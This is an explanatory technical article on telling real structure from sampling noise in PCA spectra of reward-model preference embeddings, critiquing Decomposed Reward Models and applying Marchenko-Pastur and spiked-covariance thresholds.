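# Telling signal from noise in the spectrum of reward model preference embeddings

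## What a preference spectrum is and why its size matters

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a chatbot's responses. Developers train it on human choices between pairs of responses and then use its scores to train the chatbot, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Just before it computes a score, the reward model turns the prompt and response into a vector called the preference embedding, a list of often thousands of numbers. Researchers collect many of these vectors, split their variation into perpendicular directions, and measure the variance along each. These variances, sorted from largest to smallest, make up the spectrum.

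Some researchers interpret the directions as separate human preferences, such as one for safety and another for humour. On this reading, the number of directions estimates how many things people care about, or how much they differ. But any collection of vectors yields a full set of directions, even if the vectors are random numbers. Counting preferences this way therefore requires a rule for distinguishing directions that reflect real structure from those that arise by chance in the sample.

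### From choices to difference vectors

The data are pairwise choices, in which a person sees a prompt and two responses and picks one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's choices between chatbot responses. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions change. The person preferred the second, longer answer. The dataset contains that choice but not the reason for it, which may have been that the answer was more up to date, included a caveat or was simply longer.

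What a reward model can learn also depends on which responses people had to choose between. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the model may learn coarse lessons about format or refusals and nothing about subtle truthfulness.

To get from choices to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

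P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a 50% chance. A gap of one point gives 73%, and one of three points gives 95%. Adding 100 to every score wouldn't change these probabilities, so we can only learn the differences between scores from choices.

The last step inside the reward model is usually linear. Write φ(x, y) for the embedding of a prompt and response, and w for a vector of weights of the same length. The linear reward head computes

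r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y),

which means multiplying each coordinate of the embedding by its weight and adding up the results. Embeddings are long: Liu and colleagues list 768 coordinates for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

Since only score gaps matter, the two embeddings in a pair matter only through their difference. The difference vector is the embedding of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one:

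z = φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected)

The score gap is then w·z, and training the head amounts to a logistic regression on difference vectors. Suppose the chosen response has the embedding (4, 1), the rejected one has (1, 2), and the weights are (0.5, 0.5). The scores are 2.5 and 1.5. The difference vector is (3, −1), the gap is 1, and the model assigns a 73% probability to the chosen response being preferred. The subtraction removes whatever the two embeddings have in common.

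A preference can be described as a direction because the weights w are a vector in the same space as the embeddings. A pair of responses agrees with that preference when w·z is positive. Two people with different tastes would have different vectors w.

### Covariance, eigenvectors and principal components

In the four difference vectors (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), each coordinate averages zero, so its variance is its average square. This is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 5 for both coordinates. Their covariance is their average product, (9 + 9 − 1 − 1) / 4 = 4, which is positive because the coordinates tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix collects these numbers in a square table, here with the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5).

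An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch. Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 9. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so the eigenvalue there is 1. For a covariance matrix, each eigenvalue is also the variance of the data along its eigenvector. The total variance is 10 whether we add 5 + 5 along the original axes or 9 + 1 along the eigenvectors, and the (1, 1) direction accounts for 90% of it.

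Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same with any number of coordinates. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on until no directions are left. The spectrum of the four vectors is 9, 1. The sign of a component is arbitrary (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016, *Principal component analysis*), so (1, 1) and (−1, −1) describe the same component. The sign of a preference matters, though, because liking long answers is the opposite of disliking them.

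PCA always finds directions, whether or not the data has any structure. Every covariance matrix is symmetric, and a symmetric matrix with p rows and p columns has p real eigenvalues and a set of p perpendicular eigenvectors. PCA on 4,096-dimensional embeddings therefore gives 4,096 directions, even if the embeddings are random numbers. The sample size limits how many of those directions have nonzero variance, because n vectors can vary along at most n − 1 directions once their average is subtracted. A thousand random vectors of length 4,096 would give 999 directions with some variance and 3,097 with none. With 5,000 random vectors, all 4,096 eigenvalues would be positive.

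The existence of these eigenvectors is not evidence that they capture anything meaningful about people. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses them to build what it calls Decomposed Reward Models. It goes from the 4,096 eigenvectors of a Llama-3.1-8B embedding to "a large number of meaningful preference vectors", though it leaves open whether directions far down the list are mostly noise.

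An uneven spectrum is not by itself evidence of structure, because random data can produce one too. Johnstone and Paul (2018), in *PCA in High Dimensions*, show a case with 100 variables in which the true variance is exactly 1 in every direction, yet the eigenvalues computed from samples spread over an order of magnitude. PCA finds the directions that vary most in the sample, so chance inflates its largest eigenvalues considerably. This effect grows with the ratio of coordinates to observations.

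A common rule is to keep enough components to reach a fixed share of the total variance. Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% as a popular, if subjective, cut-off. If the data were pure noise with equal true variance in 100 directions, it would take 70 of them to reach that share, and in a sample the rule would still keep dozens of components. The rule is harmless for its original purpose of compressing data. Jolliffe and Cadima describe the main uses of PCA as descriptive rather than inferential, but counting the real directions is an inference from the sample to whatever produced it, so it needs some account of what noise alone would produce.

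### Three meanings of "real"

When someone calls a direction real, they may mean that it is larger than sampling noise would produce, that it predicts choices, or that people differ along it. Evidence for one of these properties is rarely evidence for another.

A direction is larger than sampling noise if its eigenvalue exceeds what structureless data of the same size would give. Eigenvalue thresholds test only this property of the embeddings, which implies little about preference. For example, if the pattern of the four vectors above were repeated over thousands of pairs, the eigenvalue of 9 would certainly exceed sampling noise. But the vectors come in opposite pairs, so any weights w that rank one chosen response above its rival must rank another chosen response below its rival. No linear head can therefore get more than half of these choices right. In real embeddings, a direction like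 this might track a response's language or length, which can vary a lot whether or not they affect people's preferences.

Even a direction well above the noise may not match any single quality of the responses, because PCA's directions are always perpendicular and those of the underlying qualities may not be. Suppose responses vary in two equally strong ways whose directions lie 60 degrees apart. PCA returns the line halfway between them and the line perpendicular to that, neither of which is an original direction. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on PCA in neuroscience, show datasets of quite different shapes that share the same principal components, so an analyst cannot tell from the components alone which kind of data produced them.

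A direction is predictive if scores along it help to forecast choices that were not used to find it. Testing on new choices matters a great deal in high dimensions. For any 1,000 linearly independent difference vectors z of length 4,096, some w makes w·z positive for every one, even if people chose by tossing coins, so only new choices count as evidence that a direction is predictive. Size is also a poor guide, since a small shift in the embedding could separate correct answers from incorrect ones and predict most choices, while a large shift in style predicts few.

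People differ along a direction if their individual weights on it vary by more than the error in estimating them. A feature can predict choices very well without revealing any disagreement, as accuracy does if everyone prefers accurate answers to the same degree. If half of a population always picks the shorter response and the other half always picks the longer one, their pooled choices show no preference about length, even though length decided every choice. To detect this disagreement, an analyst needs to know who made each choice and needs several choices from each person.

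Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found a direction that passed one of these tests, but individual differences did not pass the other. They used choices by 200 people from Community Alignment, a preference dataset collected in five countries, to fit one shared direction and an adjustment for each person. The shared direction ranked about 67% of held-out pairs correctly, against 64% for the original reward model. Removing all the personal adjustments changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, well within the noise. Their method could have missed weaker individual preferences, or preferences that the embedding encodes in some other way, so they do not conclude that the 200 people agreed.

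A comparison with noise is enough to show that a set of embeddings has twelve dimensions of structure. To show that people's choices depend on twelve qualities, we also need predictions of new choices. Claiming that people disagree in twelve ways, or recommending a separate reward model for each user, requires evidence of differences between people. A spectrum by itself can support only the claim about the embeddings, yet many arguments about human values start from one.

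### What depends on the count

These arguments mostly concern how many reward models a developer should have. Luo and colleagues conclude from their decomposition that a single reward head cannot represent the range of human preferences. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, warn that one global model may miss differences between users. They too describe PCA directions as interpretable parts of preference.

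Others rely on the number being small. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a proposal for bringing democratic procedures into AI training, builds on earlier work which holds that a few dimensions can capture the diversity of a population's preferences. If that is right, a handful of shared reward functions, mixed in different proportions for different people, would serve everyone. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) calls the methods built on this idea strong evidence that shared factors can often represent individual rewards. They may well be, but a method's success with five factors doesn't show that people differ in five ways. The Community Alignment result would be consistent with just one dimension.

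A developer who mistakes noise for preference ends up with reward heads that fit the quirks of one dataset, and may tell users that these represent their values. If the developer instead overlooks a real division, the chatbot is trained on a score that suits the larger group, or possibly no group. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No single score can match all three majorities, even though each group's ranking is consistent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) simulates data with a cyclic component that varies between types of annotator, then measures how far a single fitted reward falls short of matching the pooled choices.

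## Deciding which matrix to decompose

The same choices can produce several matrices, each with its own spectrum. The three that matter here are the covariance of the difference vectors, a table of who chose what, and the covariance of people's individual weights. A large eigenvalue means something different in each, so an analyst has to pick the matrix before asking how many of its eigenvalues exceed noise.

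### Three matrices from the same choices

The covariance of difference vectors has one row and one column for each embedding coordinate. An analyst can compute it from pooled data without knowing who made which choice. A large eigenvalue means the gap between the two responses in a pair varies a lot along some direction, such as bullet points versus prose, whether or not anyone cares about that difference.

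The users-by-pairs choice matrix has a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses. An entry is +1 if the person picked response A and −1 if they picked response B. Subtracting each column's average removes the consensus, so a pair on which everyone agrees contributes nothing. A large eigenvalue of the covariance between columns then means that choices on different pairs are correlated. For example, people who pick the blunt answer to one question tend to pick it for others too. This matrix involves no embeddings, so it can reveal disagreements that the embedding misses. But many people have to judge the same pairs, and the eigenvectors cover only those pairs, so they can't be used to score a new response.

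Between-user covariance is the covariance of people's deviations from the shared weights, such as the personal adjustments that Eldagla and colleagues fitted. If an eigenvalue is larger than errors in estimating the weights would produce, people weight the corresponding direction differently.

Suppose again that everyone prefers accurate answers but people split evenly over length. Length could then produce a large eigenvalue in the choice matrix and in the between-user covariance, while accuracy would produce none in either. In the covariance of difference vectors, each attribute's eigenvalue could be large or small, depending on how much the responses vary in that attribute.

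| Matrix | What it requires | What a large eigenvalue means | If coin tosses replaced every choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance of difference vectors | Embeddings of response pairs | Response pairs vary a lot along a direction | Almost nothing would change |
| Users-by-pairs choices | Many people judging the same pairs | Choices on different pairs go together | Only noise would remain |
| Between-user covariance | Embeddings and many choices per person | People weight a direction differently | Only estimation error would remain |

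### Decomposed Reward Models

Luo and colleagues decomposed the first of these matrices, the covariance of difference vectors. They used about 550,000 pairs from a mixture of public datasets, some labelled by people and others by GPT models. They computed embeddings with two existing reward models, Gemma-2B-RM and Llama3-8B-RM, and one existing chat model, gemma-2-9b-it, and left all three unchanged. They then ran PCA on the difference vectors and used each eigenvector w as the weights of a new reward head. Since the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, they also considered −w.

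Luo and colleagues tested the 100 heads with the largest eigenvalues on two benchmarks. RewardBench covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The other, Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), comes from *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 Turbo wrote its prompts, responses and judging criteria so that the better response under one criterion is the worse one under another. For example, one of two essays defending pineapple on pizza discusses nutrition and history, and the other discusses economics. Which is better depends on whether the criterion is the use of verified facts or the discussion of the impact on the food industry. Without a criterion, the models Pitis and colleagues tested agreed with the labels about half the time. Luo and colleagues used five RPR categories, each with just over 80 examples.

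Some heads did much better on a category than a single head trained on the same data in the usual way. With Gemma-2B-RM, the best head for humour was 96.4% accurate, against 69.0% for the trained head. For user-friendliness the figures were 79.8% and 50.6%. The gaps were smaller with Llama3-8B-RM, where the best humour head reached 95.2% against 89.3%. The head with the largest eigenvalue had the highest overall accuracy of the 100. With Gemma-2B-RM it scored 73.5% on both benchmarks, while the trained head scored 73.3% on RewardBench and 71.4% on RPR. Most of the other strong heads were among the first 40.

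To serve a new user, the method combines the heads using a few of that user's choices. It borrows this step from Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*. Each head i gets a weight

kᵢ = exp(−Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ),

where Lᵢ is its average logistic loss on the user's labelled pairs. Heads that fit those pairs better count for more, and the final score is the weighted sum of all the heads' scores. In the experiments, each "user" was a benchmark category. The method saw 5 labelled pairs per category on RPR and 15 on RewardBench.

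Luo and colleagues compared the PCA heads with a single trained head, 100 heads pointing in random directions, and Shared-Base, a design from Lee and colleagues that trains many heads on one network. All the methods with several heads used the same weighting step. The table gives overall accuracy in percent.

| Heads | Gemma-2B-RM, RPR | Gemma-2B-RM, RewardBench | Llama3-8B-RM, RPR | Llama3-8B-RM, RewardBench | gemma-2-9b-it, RPR | gemma-2-9b-it, RewardBench |
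|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained head | 71.4 | 73.3 | 84.4 | 87.1 | 74.6 | 75.9 |
| Shared-Base | 72.1 | 74.0 | 83.2 | 87.3 | – | – |
| Random (uniform) | 84.8 | 78.7 | 82.3 | 85.7 | 63.0 | 77.0 |
| Random (Gaussian) | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.5 | 86.8 | – | – |
| PCA | 90.0 | 81.4 | 93.1 | 88.5 | 79.6 | 83.0 |

The PCA heads scored best in every column. For gemma-2-9b-it, the paper's text gives their lead over the single trained head as 7.8% on RewardBench and 26% on RPR, but those figures match their lead over the random heads. Their relative gains over the trained head are 9.4% and 6.7%.

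Shared-Base barely improved on a single head, and its scores did not change across 20 samples of labelled pairs. Its heads were probably almost identical, a failure that Lee and colleagues warn can happen in some settings.

Performance levelled off at about 100 heads, though the two reward models' embeddings have 2,048 and 4,096 dimensions. Luo and colleagues did not inspect every head, so they leave open whether the last 100 heads "primarily capture noise or meaningful subtleties".

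### What the labels contribute to the spectrum

The PCA step makes almost no use of people's choices. Suppose someone had picked the other response in a pair. The chosen and rejected embeddings would swap places, and their difference z would become −z. But each pair contributes to the covariance through the matrix zzᵀ, which would stay the same because (−z)(−z)ᵀ = zzᵀ. The average over all pairs, E[zzᵀ], would therefore be the same if people had chosen at random, or if every one of them had made the opposite choice.

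PCA normally subtracts the mean first, and this lets the labels in. If μ = E[z] is the average difference vector, the centred covariance is

Σ = E[zzᵀ] − μμᵀ.

Swapping labels changes μ, and so changes Σ, but leaves E[zzᵀ] the same. Σ is E[zzᵀ] minus μμᵀ, a rank-one matrix, whose rows are all multiples of a single vector. By a standard result called interlacing, the first eigenvalue of Σ lies between the first and second eigenvalues of E[zzᵀ], the second lies between the second and third, and so on. Relabelling all 550,000 pairs could therefore change the number of eigenvalues of Σ above a fixed threshold by at most one.

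Labels can greatly affect prediction while having little effect on the spectrum. No linear head could get more than half of the choices right for the four difference vectors from the previous section, (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Swapping the labels of the second and fourth pairs gives (3, 3) twice and (1, −1) twice. E[zzᵀ] still has the eigenvalues 9 and 1, but the weights (2, −1) now give every pair a score gap of 3 and so predict every choice correctly.

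PCA would rank that perfect predictor last. The new mean is (2, 1), and the centred covariance has eigenvalues 5 and 0. The first component lies along (1, 2), which gets the (3, 3) pairs right and the (1, −1) pairs wrong. The second lies along (2, −1) and gives every pair the same positive score gap, so it predicts every pair correctly but has zero variance.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, describe the extreme case in which every preferred response differs from its rival by the same vector. The difference vectors then have no variance, so PCA has no first component to find, but their average recovers the vector exactly. Im and Li also compared the two methods for steering, which means adding a vector to a chatbot's internal activations to change its behaviour. The average difference worked better than the first principal component on all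 seven behaviours compared in Llama-7B-Chat. For corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction, the accuracies were 90% and 68% respectively. Steering a model is a different task from predicting choices, but both depend on finding the shift from one kind of response to the other.

For a given embedding, the spectrum describes how the responses in a dataset differ, which depends on the prompts and on the models that wrote the responses. A change in people's tastes would hardly affect the spectrum if the responses stayed the same, but adding responses from a chatbot with a very different style could change it a lot.

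It makes sense to decompose E[zzᵀ] without centring and to analyse μ separately, since μ holds the label information that centring would mix into the spectrum. The proof also shows that randomly flipping the signs of whole difference vectors can't serve as a noise comparison, because it leaves E[zzᵀ] unchanged. Flipping the signs of individual entries does change it.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses "preference embedding" differently, to mean vectors that reproduce a table of how strongly each response beats each other response. The entry for A against B is minus the entry for B against A, so the labels are the data in this table. The table can also represent cyclic preferences, which a single score per response cannot.

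### The derivation linking PCA to preference learning

Luo and colleagues support their reading of the eigenvectors with a derivation. They consider a reward head that maximises

J(w) = E[log σ(w·z)] − λ|w|²,

where the first term rewards correct predictions and the second, with λ > 0, penalises large weights. At the maximum the gradient is zero, so

E[(1 − σ(w·z)) z] = 2λw.

For small score gaps x, 1 − σ(x) is approximately 1/2 + cx for some constant c. They assume that the data are centred, so the 1/2 contributes nothing, and are left with

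c E[zzᵀ] w = 2λw.

This looks like the equation for an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and they conclude that the learned preference direction aligns with an eigenvector under certain conditions. They describe the connection as approximate.

The paper does not give the value of c. The function 1 − σ(x) falls as x rises, and its slope at zero is −1/4, so c = −1/4 and the equation becomes

E[zzᵀ] w = −8λw.

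A nonzero solution would require E[zzᵀ] to have a negative eigenvalue. It has none, because each eigenvalue is the average of a squared quantity, so the only solution is w = 0. This also holds without the approximation, because J is strictly concave and so has a single maximum, and its gradient at w = 0 is E[z]/2, which is zero for centred data. Training a head on centred difference vectors with this penalty would therefore give w = 0.

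The paper also considers fixing the length of w at 1, which excludes the zero solution. Under this constraint, when gaps are small, the best direction is the last principal component rather than one of the top ones. This follows from the approximation log σ(x) ≈ −log 2 + x/2 − x²/8, where x is the gap. The x/2 term averages to zero on centred data, so the best direction is the one with the smallest average squared gap.

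If the mean stays in, the same approximation gives

μ/2 − E[zzᵀ]w/4 − 2λw = 0, and so w = 2(E[zzᵀ] + 8λI)⁻¹μ,

where I is the identity matrix. This is a sensible reward head, but it is not an eigenvector in general. Its component along an eigenvector vᵢ of E[zzᵀ] with eigenvalue mᵢ is 2(vᵢ·μ) / (mᵢ + 8λ). A direction gets a lot of weight when the average shift from rejected to chosen is large along it. A large eigenvalue reduces the weight.

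With no penalty, the formula gives a multiple of (2, −1) in the relabelled example, the perfect predictor that PCA ranks last. With a very large penalty, w points along μ, the average difference that worked best for Im and Li.

### Why the heads still predict choices

The flaw in the derivation does not invalidate the experimental results. Many of the PCA heads predict choices, some very well, and their success needs another explanation.

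Luck accounts for some of the accuracy reported for individual categories, because each figure comes from the best of 100 heads, chosen on the same examples used to measure its accuracy. If each head guessed at random on 80 examples, its accuracy would average 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.25/80), or 5.6 percentage points. The best of 100 such heads would score about 2.5 standard deviations above average, or 64%. If the analyst could also reverse any head's choices, the best would reach about 65%. With Gemma-2B-RM, the best heads for the five RPR categories scored between 80% and 96%, well above what random guessing would produce.

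But coin tosses are too weak a baseline, because they are independent from one example to the next, whereas a fixed direction treats similar pairs similarly. In the humour category, the funnier response should nearly always win, so the difference vectors probably share a common shift. A random direction gets most of the category right if it happens to point partly along that shift, and most of it wrong if it points partly against it. If the common shift is half as long as a typical pair's deviation from it, and those deviations spread over many directions, the best of 100 random directions would score close to 90%.

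Random directions are therefore a fairer comparison. They use the same embeddings, the same examples and the same selection of the best, and differ from the PCA heads only in not depending on the covariance. Eldagla and colleagues use this kind of baseline to interpret their shared direction, comparing its alignment with 11 named concepts against that of 10,000 random directions.

Luo and colleagues ran random heads through the weighting step, though they did not report the best random head for each category. With Gemma-2B-RM, the random heads scored 84.8% on RPR, compared with 90.0% for the PCA heads and 71.4% for the single trained head. So in this case, most of the improvement over the trained head (13.4 of 18.6 points) came from having many varied heads and five labelled examples to weight them by.

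PCA heads did beat random heads in the other tests. With gemma-2-9b-it, random heads scored 63.0% on RPR, well below both the trained head and the PCA heads. High-variance directions may simply describe how responses differ more efficiently than random ones, which would help with almost any labelling task.

The size of PCA's advantage is hard to judge because the random baselines vary. In thousands of dimensions, uniform and Gaussian draws should give nearly the same mix of directions if both are centred on zero. Yet on RPR, the uniform heads scored 7.7 points higher than the Gaussian ones with Gemma-2B-RM and 5.2 points lower with Llama3-8B-RM. The reported standard deviations are for 20 samples of labelled pairs, and may not include the variation between different sets of 100 random heads. PCA's lead over the better random set was 5.2 points with Gemma-2B-RM and 5.6 with Llama3-8B-RM. These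 leads are similar in size to the gaps between the random sets, so it would be worth redrawing the random heads many times.

The weighting step also uses the labels that PCA ignored. Luo and colleagues' 100 heads are 50 components and their negatives. Since log σ(x) − log σ(−x) = x, the loss of −w minus the loss of w is w·z̄, where z̄ is the average of the user's five labelled difference vectors after the method rescales them, so the weight on w is exp(w·z̄) times the weight on −w. Whether a component counts for or against a response therefore depends entirely on z̄.

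When the score gaps are small, the net weight on each component is roughly proportional to w·z̄. The final head is then approximately the average difference vector of the labelled pairs, restricted to the 50 directions that PCA kept. This is close to the averaging that Im and Li recommend, but in a smaller space.

None of this explains why the unweighted first component did about as well as the trained head. Luo and colleagues argue that the direction with the most variance is the most informative. Another possibility is that training a reward model increases the variance along its reward direction. This is an inference, but there is a plausible mechanism. For each training pair, the gradient of the logistic loss pushes z in the direction of w, which widens the score gap. Some pairs differ clearly in quality, others barely differ, and people disagree about some of them, so the gaps end up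 uneven, which adds variance along w. The top component would then resemble the trained head because the embedding already contains the preferences that the model learned from its training labels, and relabelling the pairs afterwards would not remove them.

This account fits measurements by Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, which Luo and colleagues cite as the source of both their reward models. Yang and colleagues trained reward models from a small chat model. Accuracy was 63.8% when they kept its embedding fixed and trained only a new head, and rose to 72.1% when they let the embedding change too, so training evidently reshapes the embedding in ways that matter for preference.

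Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, measured the angle between the embeddings of sound and harmful advice. The angle was 27.6° and 31.3° in two reward models, compared with 19.0° and 18.9° in the language models they were trained from. In the first reward model, the score gap between sound and harmful advice averaged 37 points with a standard deviation of 13, so the gaps were uneven. However, an angle reflects separation in every direction, and Luo and colleagues used different reward models.

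Puri and Prakash also found that further training can instead reduce the variance along the reward direction. After they fine-tuned the first reward model on 1,000 pairs from a single domain, the angle fell to about 4° and the standard deviation of the score gap fell to about 2. This happened even when the new training only taught the model to prefer politer medical advice. The effect of reward training may therefore depend on how broad the training data is.

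A direct test would be to embed the same pairs with a reward model and with the language model it came from, then measure how closely each model's top component aligns with the trained reward head. If the alignment is much closer in the reward model, that model's largest eigenvalue mostly reflects the pooled preference it learned in training.

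## How large an eigenvalue noise alone can produce

Whichever matrix an analyst picks, some of its eigenvalues will be large by chance. Suppose n independent vectors have d coordinates each, and every coordinate is independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². Statisticians call this noise isotropic because its variance is the same in every direction. All d eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix equal σ², but the sample eigenvalues spread out around that value. *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis* (Johnstone, 2001) gives an example with ten vectors of length ten and σ² = 1, in which the sample eigenvalues ranged from 0.003 to 3.07.

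### The Marchenko-Pastur law

The amount of spread depends on the aspect ratio γ = d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of independent observations. In 1967 the mathematicians Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur found the shape that the spectrum approaches when d and n grow together and γ stays fixed. The nonzero eigenvalues fill the range from a to b, where

a = σ²(1 − √γ)² and b = σ²(1 + √γ)²,

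and their density at a point x in that range is

f(x) = √((x − a)(b − x)) / (2πσ²γx).

This range is called the bulk, and its upper end b is the bulk edge. If γ is greater than 1, a share 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues is exactly zero and f describes the rest. The largest eigenvalue converges to b, so a large sample of pure noise has no eigenvalue far above the edge. In Johnstone's example γ is 1, and the law gives a range from 0 to 4.

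A rough argument shows where the edge comes from. The squared projections of the n vectors onto a direction fixed in advance add up to about nσ², so the list of projections has length σ√n and the variance is σ². PCA instead searches all d dimensions for the direction in which the noise has the largest variance, which adds about σ√d to the length. Squaring σ(√n + √d) and dividing by n gives σ²(1 + √γ)².

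The noise doesn't have to be Gaussian. *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* (Baik and Silverstein, 2004) assumes only independent entries with a finite fourth moment. Equal variances and independent observations matter much more. Embeddings usually have neither, so they need the corrections described later.

### What a real direction looks like in a sample

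Johnstone proposed a simple model of structure plus noise, the spiked covariance model, in which all the population eigenvalues equal the noise level except for a few larger ones, the spikes. If the noise variance is 1, the variance along a spike is 1 + θ, where θ is the excess over noise. When the data are estimates of people's preference vectors, θ = 3 means real differences between people along the spike have three times the variance of the estimation error.

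Three formulas describe what happens to a spike in a large sample. It separates from the bulk only if it passes the detection threshold,

θ > √γ.

Above the threshold, its sample eigenvalue is close to

(1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ),

and the squared cosine of the angle between the sample eigenvector and the true direction is close to

(1 − γ/θ²) / (1 + γ/θ).

At θ = √γ, the second formula gives the bulk edge, (1 + √γ)², and the third gives zero. When θ is smaller, the largest sample eigenvalue is at the bulk edge, as it would be under pure noise, and its eigenvector is almost perpendicular to the true direction.

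The factor 1 + γ/θ arises because the sample direction tilts towards the noise. In any finite sample, the spike has some accidental covariance with each of the other directions, and the square of this covariance averages (1 + θ)/n. Kritchman and Nadler (2008), in *Determining the number of components in a factor model*, treat these covariances as a small perturbation. Each one raises the top eigenvalue by its square divided by the gap between the spike and the noise, or (1 + θ)/(nθ) on average. With about d such directions, the total is γ(1 + θ)/θ, which is how far the sample eigenvalue exceeds the true variance 1 + θ. This excess is larger when there are many dimensions and few observations.

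Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, worked out the transition for complex Gaussian data. They found that the random variation in the top eigenvalue also changes at the threshold. Below it, the fluctuations shrink as n^(−2/3) and have the same distribution as under pure noise. Above it, if there is a single largest spike, they shrink as n^(−1/2) and follow a normal distribution. Baik and Silverstein proved the threshold and the eigenvalue formula for real data too, Gaussian or not. They note that Debashis Paul independently reached the same limits for real Gaussian data with γ below 1. Seddik (2026), in *How Does Attention Help?*, credits Paul with the formula for the angle as well.

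The formulas work well at realistic sizes. Baik and Silverstein simulated 2,000 observations of 1,000 variables with two large population eigenvalues, 3 and 4. The formulas predict sample eigenvalues of 3.75 and 4.67. The simulations gave 3.78 and 4.59 with Gaussian data, and 3.76 and 4.67 when every underlying random entry was either −1 or 1.

In these formulas, it is easy to confuse the excess θ with the total 1 + θ, for which the threshold is 1 + √γ. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) defines θ as the excess but gives the threshold for the total. This doesn't affect its compression method, which compares sample eigenvalues directly with the bulk edge. It is also easy to mistake the squared cosine for the cosine, as *A Guide for Sparse PCA* does when it describes this limit.

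Spikes below the threshold are real, but they cannot be detected from the largest eigenvalues. Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2026), in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips*, therefore aim to count only the components that rise above the noise. Such a count does not estimate how many directions exist.

### Pooled pairs and individual users

The same embedding can have very different aspect ratios when the observations are pairs than when they are people. The table uses d = 4,096, the length of the Llama-3.1-8B embedding, and sets the noise variance to 1. The first column has roughly as many pairs as Luo and colleagues decomposed. The other two assume one estimated preference vector per user. One has 941 users, and the other has 200, as in the Community Alignment analysis by Eldagla and colleagues.

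| | 550,000 pairs | 941 users | 200 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect ratio γ | 0.0074 | 4.35 | 20.5 |
| Range of nonzero noise eigenvalues | 0.83 to 1.18 | 1.18 to 9.5 | 12.4 to 30.5 |
| Detection threshold for θ | 0.086 | 2.09 | 4.53 |
| Top sample eigenvalue if θ = 3 | 4.01 | 9.8 | 30.5, as under noise |
| Cosine with the true direction if θ = 3 | 0.998 | 0.46 | 0 |

With 550,000 pairs, a direction needs only 9% more variance than the noise to stand out. Response embeddings vary in language, length, topic and format, and the amounts of variance from these very likely differ by more than 9%. We therefore learn very little when a direction passes this test, because almost any departure from isotropy is enough to pass.

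Sampling noise changes the eigenvalues little here, even if the true spectrum is far from flat. A sample covariance matrix is a pure-noise covariance matrix multiplied on both sides by the square root of the true one, so if the pairs are independent, each sample eigenvalue lies between about 0.83 and 1.18 times the true eigenvalue of the same rank. Luo and colleagues left open whether the directions at the bottom of their list are mostly noise. The variances of those directions are probably close to correct, but the individual eigenvectors may still be arbitrary, because a sample can't separate directions whose true variances are nearly equal.

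Structure can also come from parts of the model unrelated to the responses. Seddik studies embeddings formed by averaging random vectors from a fixed vocabulary of V tokens. Even with unlimited data, the noise eigenvalues spread up to (1 + √(d/V))² times their average. With 128,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, that limit is 1.39, well above the isotropic edge of 1.18. Reward models do much more than average their token vectors, but the example shows that even simple averaging can produce noise eigenvalues above the isotropic edge.

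With 941 users, however, noise alone produces eigenvalues up to 9.5 when the true variance is 1 in every direction. A spike of θ = 3 has a true variance of 4, and its sample eigenvalue is 9.8, only 3% above the edge. The sample eigenvector has a cosine of 0.46 with the true direction, an angle of about 63 degrees, so only 21% of its squared length (the cosine squared) lies along the real difference between people. The rest is noise. An analyst who named this direction after reading the responses at either end would mostly be describing sampling noise.

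Splitting the users into two halves and checking whether both give the same direction wouldn't help much. Each half would have about 470 users, which puts the detection threshold at 2.95, barely below the spike. The cosine between each half's estimated direction and the true one would fall to about 0.09, so the two halves would appear to disagree completely. With θ = 3, the study would need about 8,200 users to reach a cosine of 0.9.

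With 200 users, even the smallest nonzero noise eigenvalue is above 12, and a direction can be detected only if real differences have more than 4.5 times the variance of the estimation error. The θ = 3 spike is below that threshold, so it can't be seen in the spectrum.

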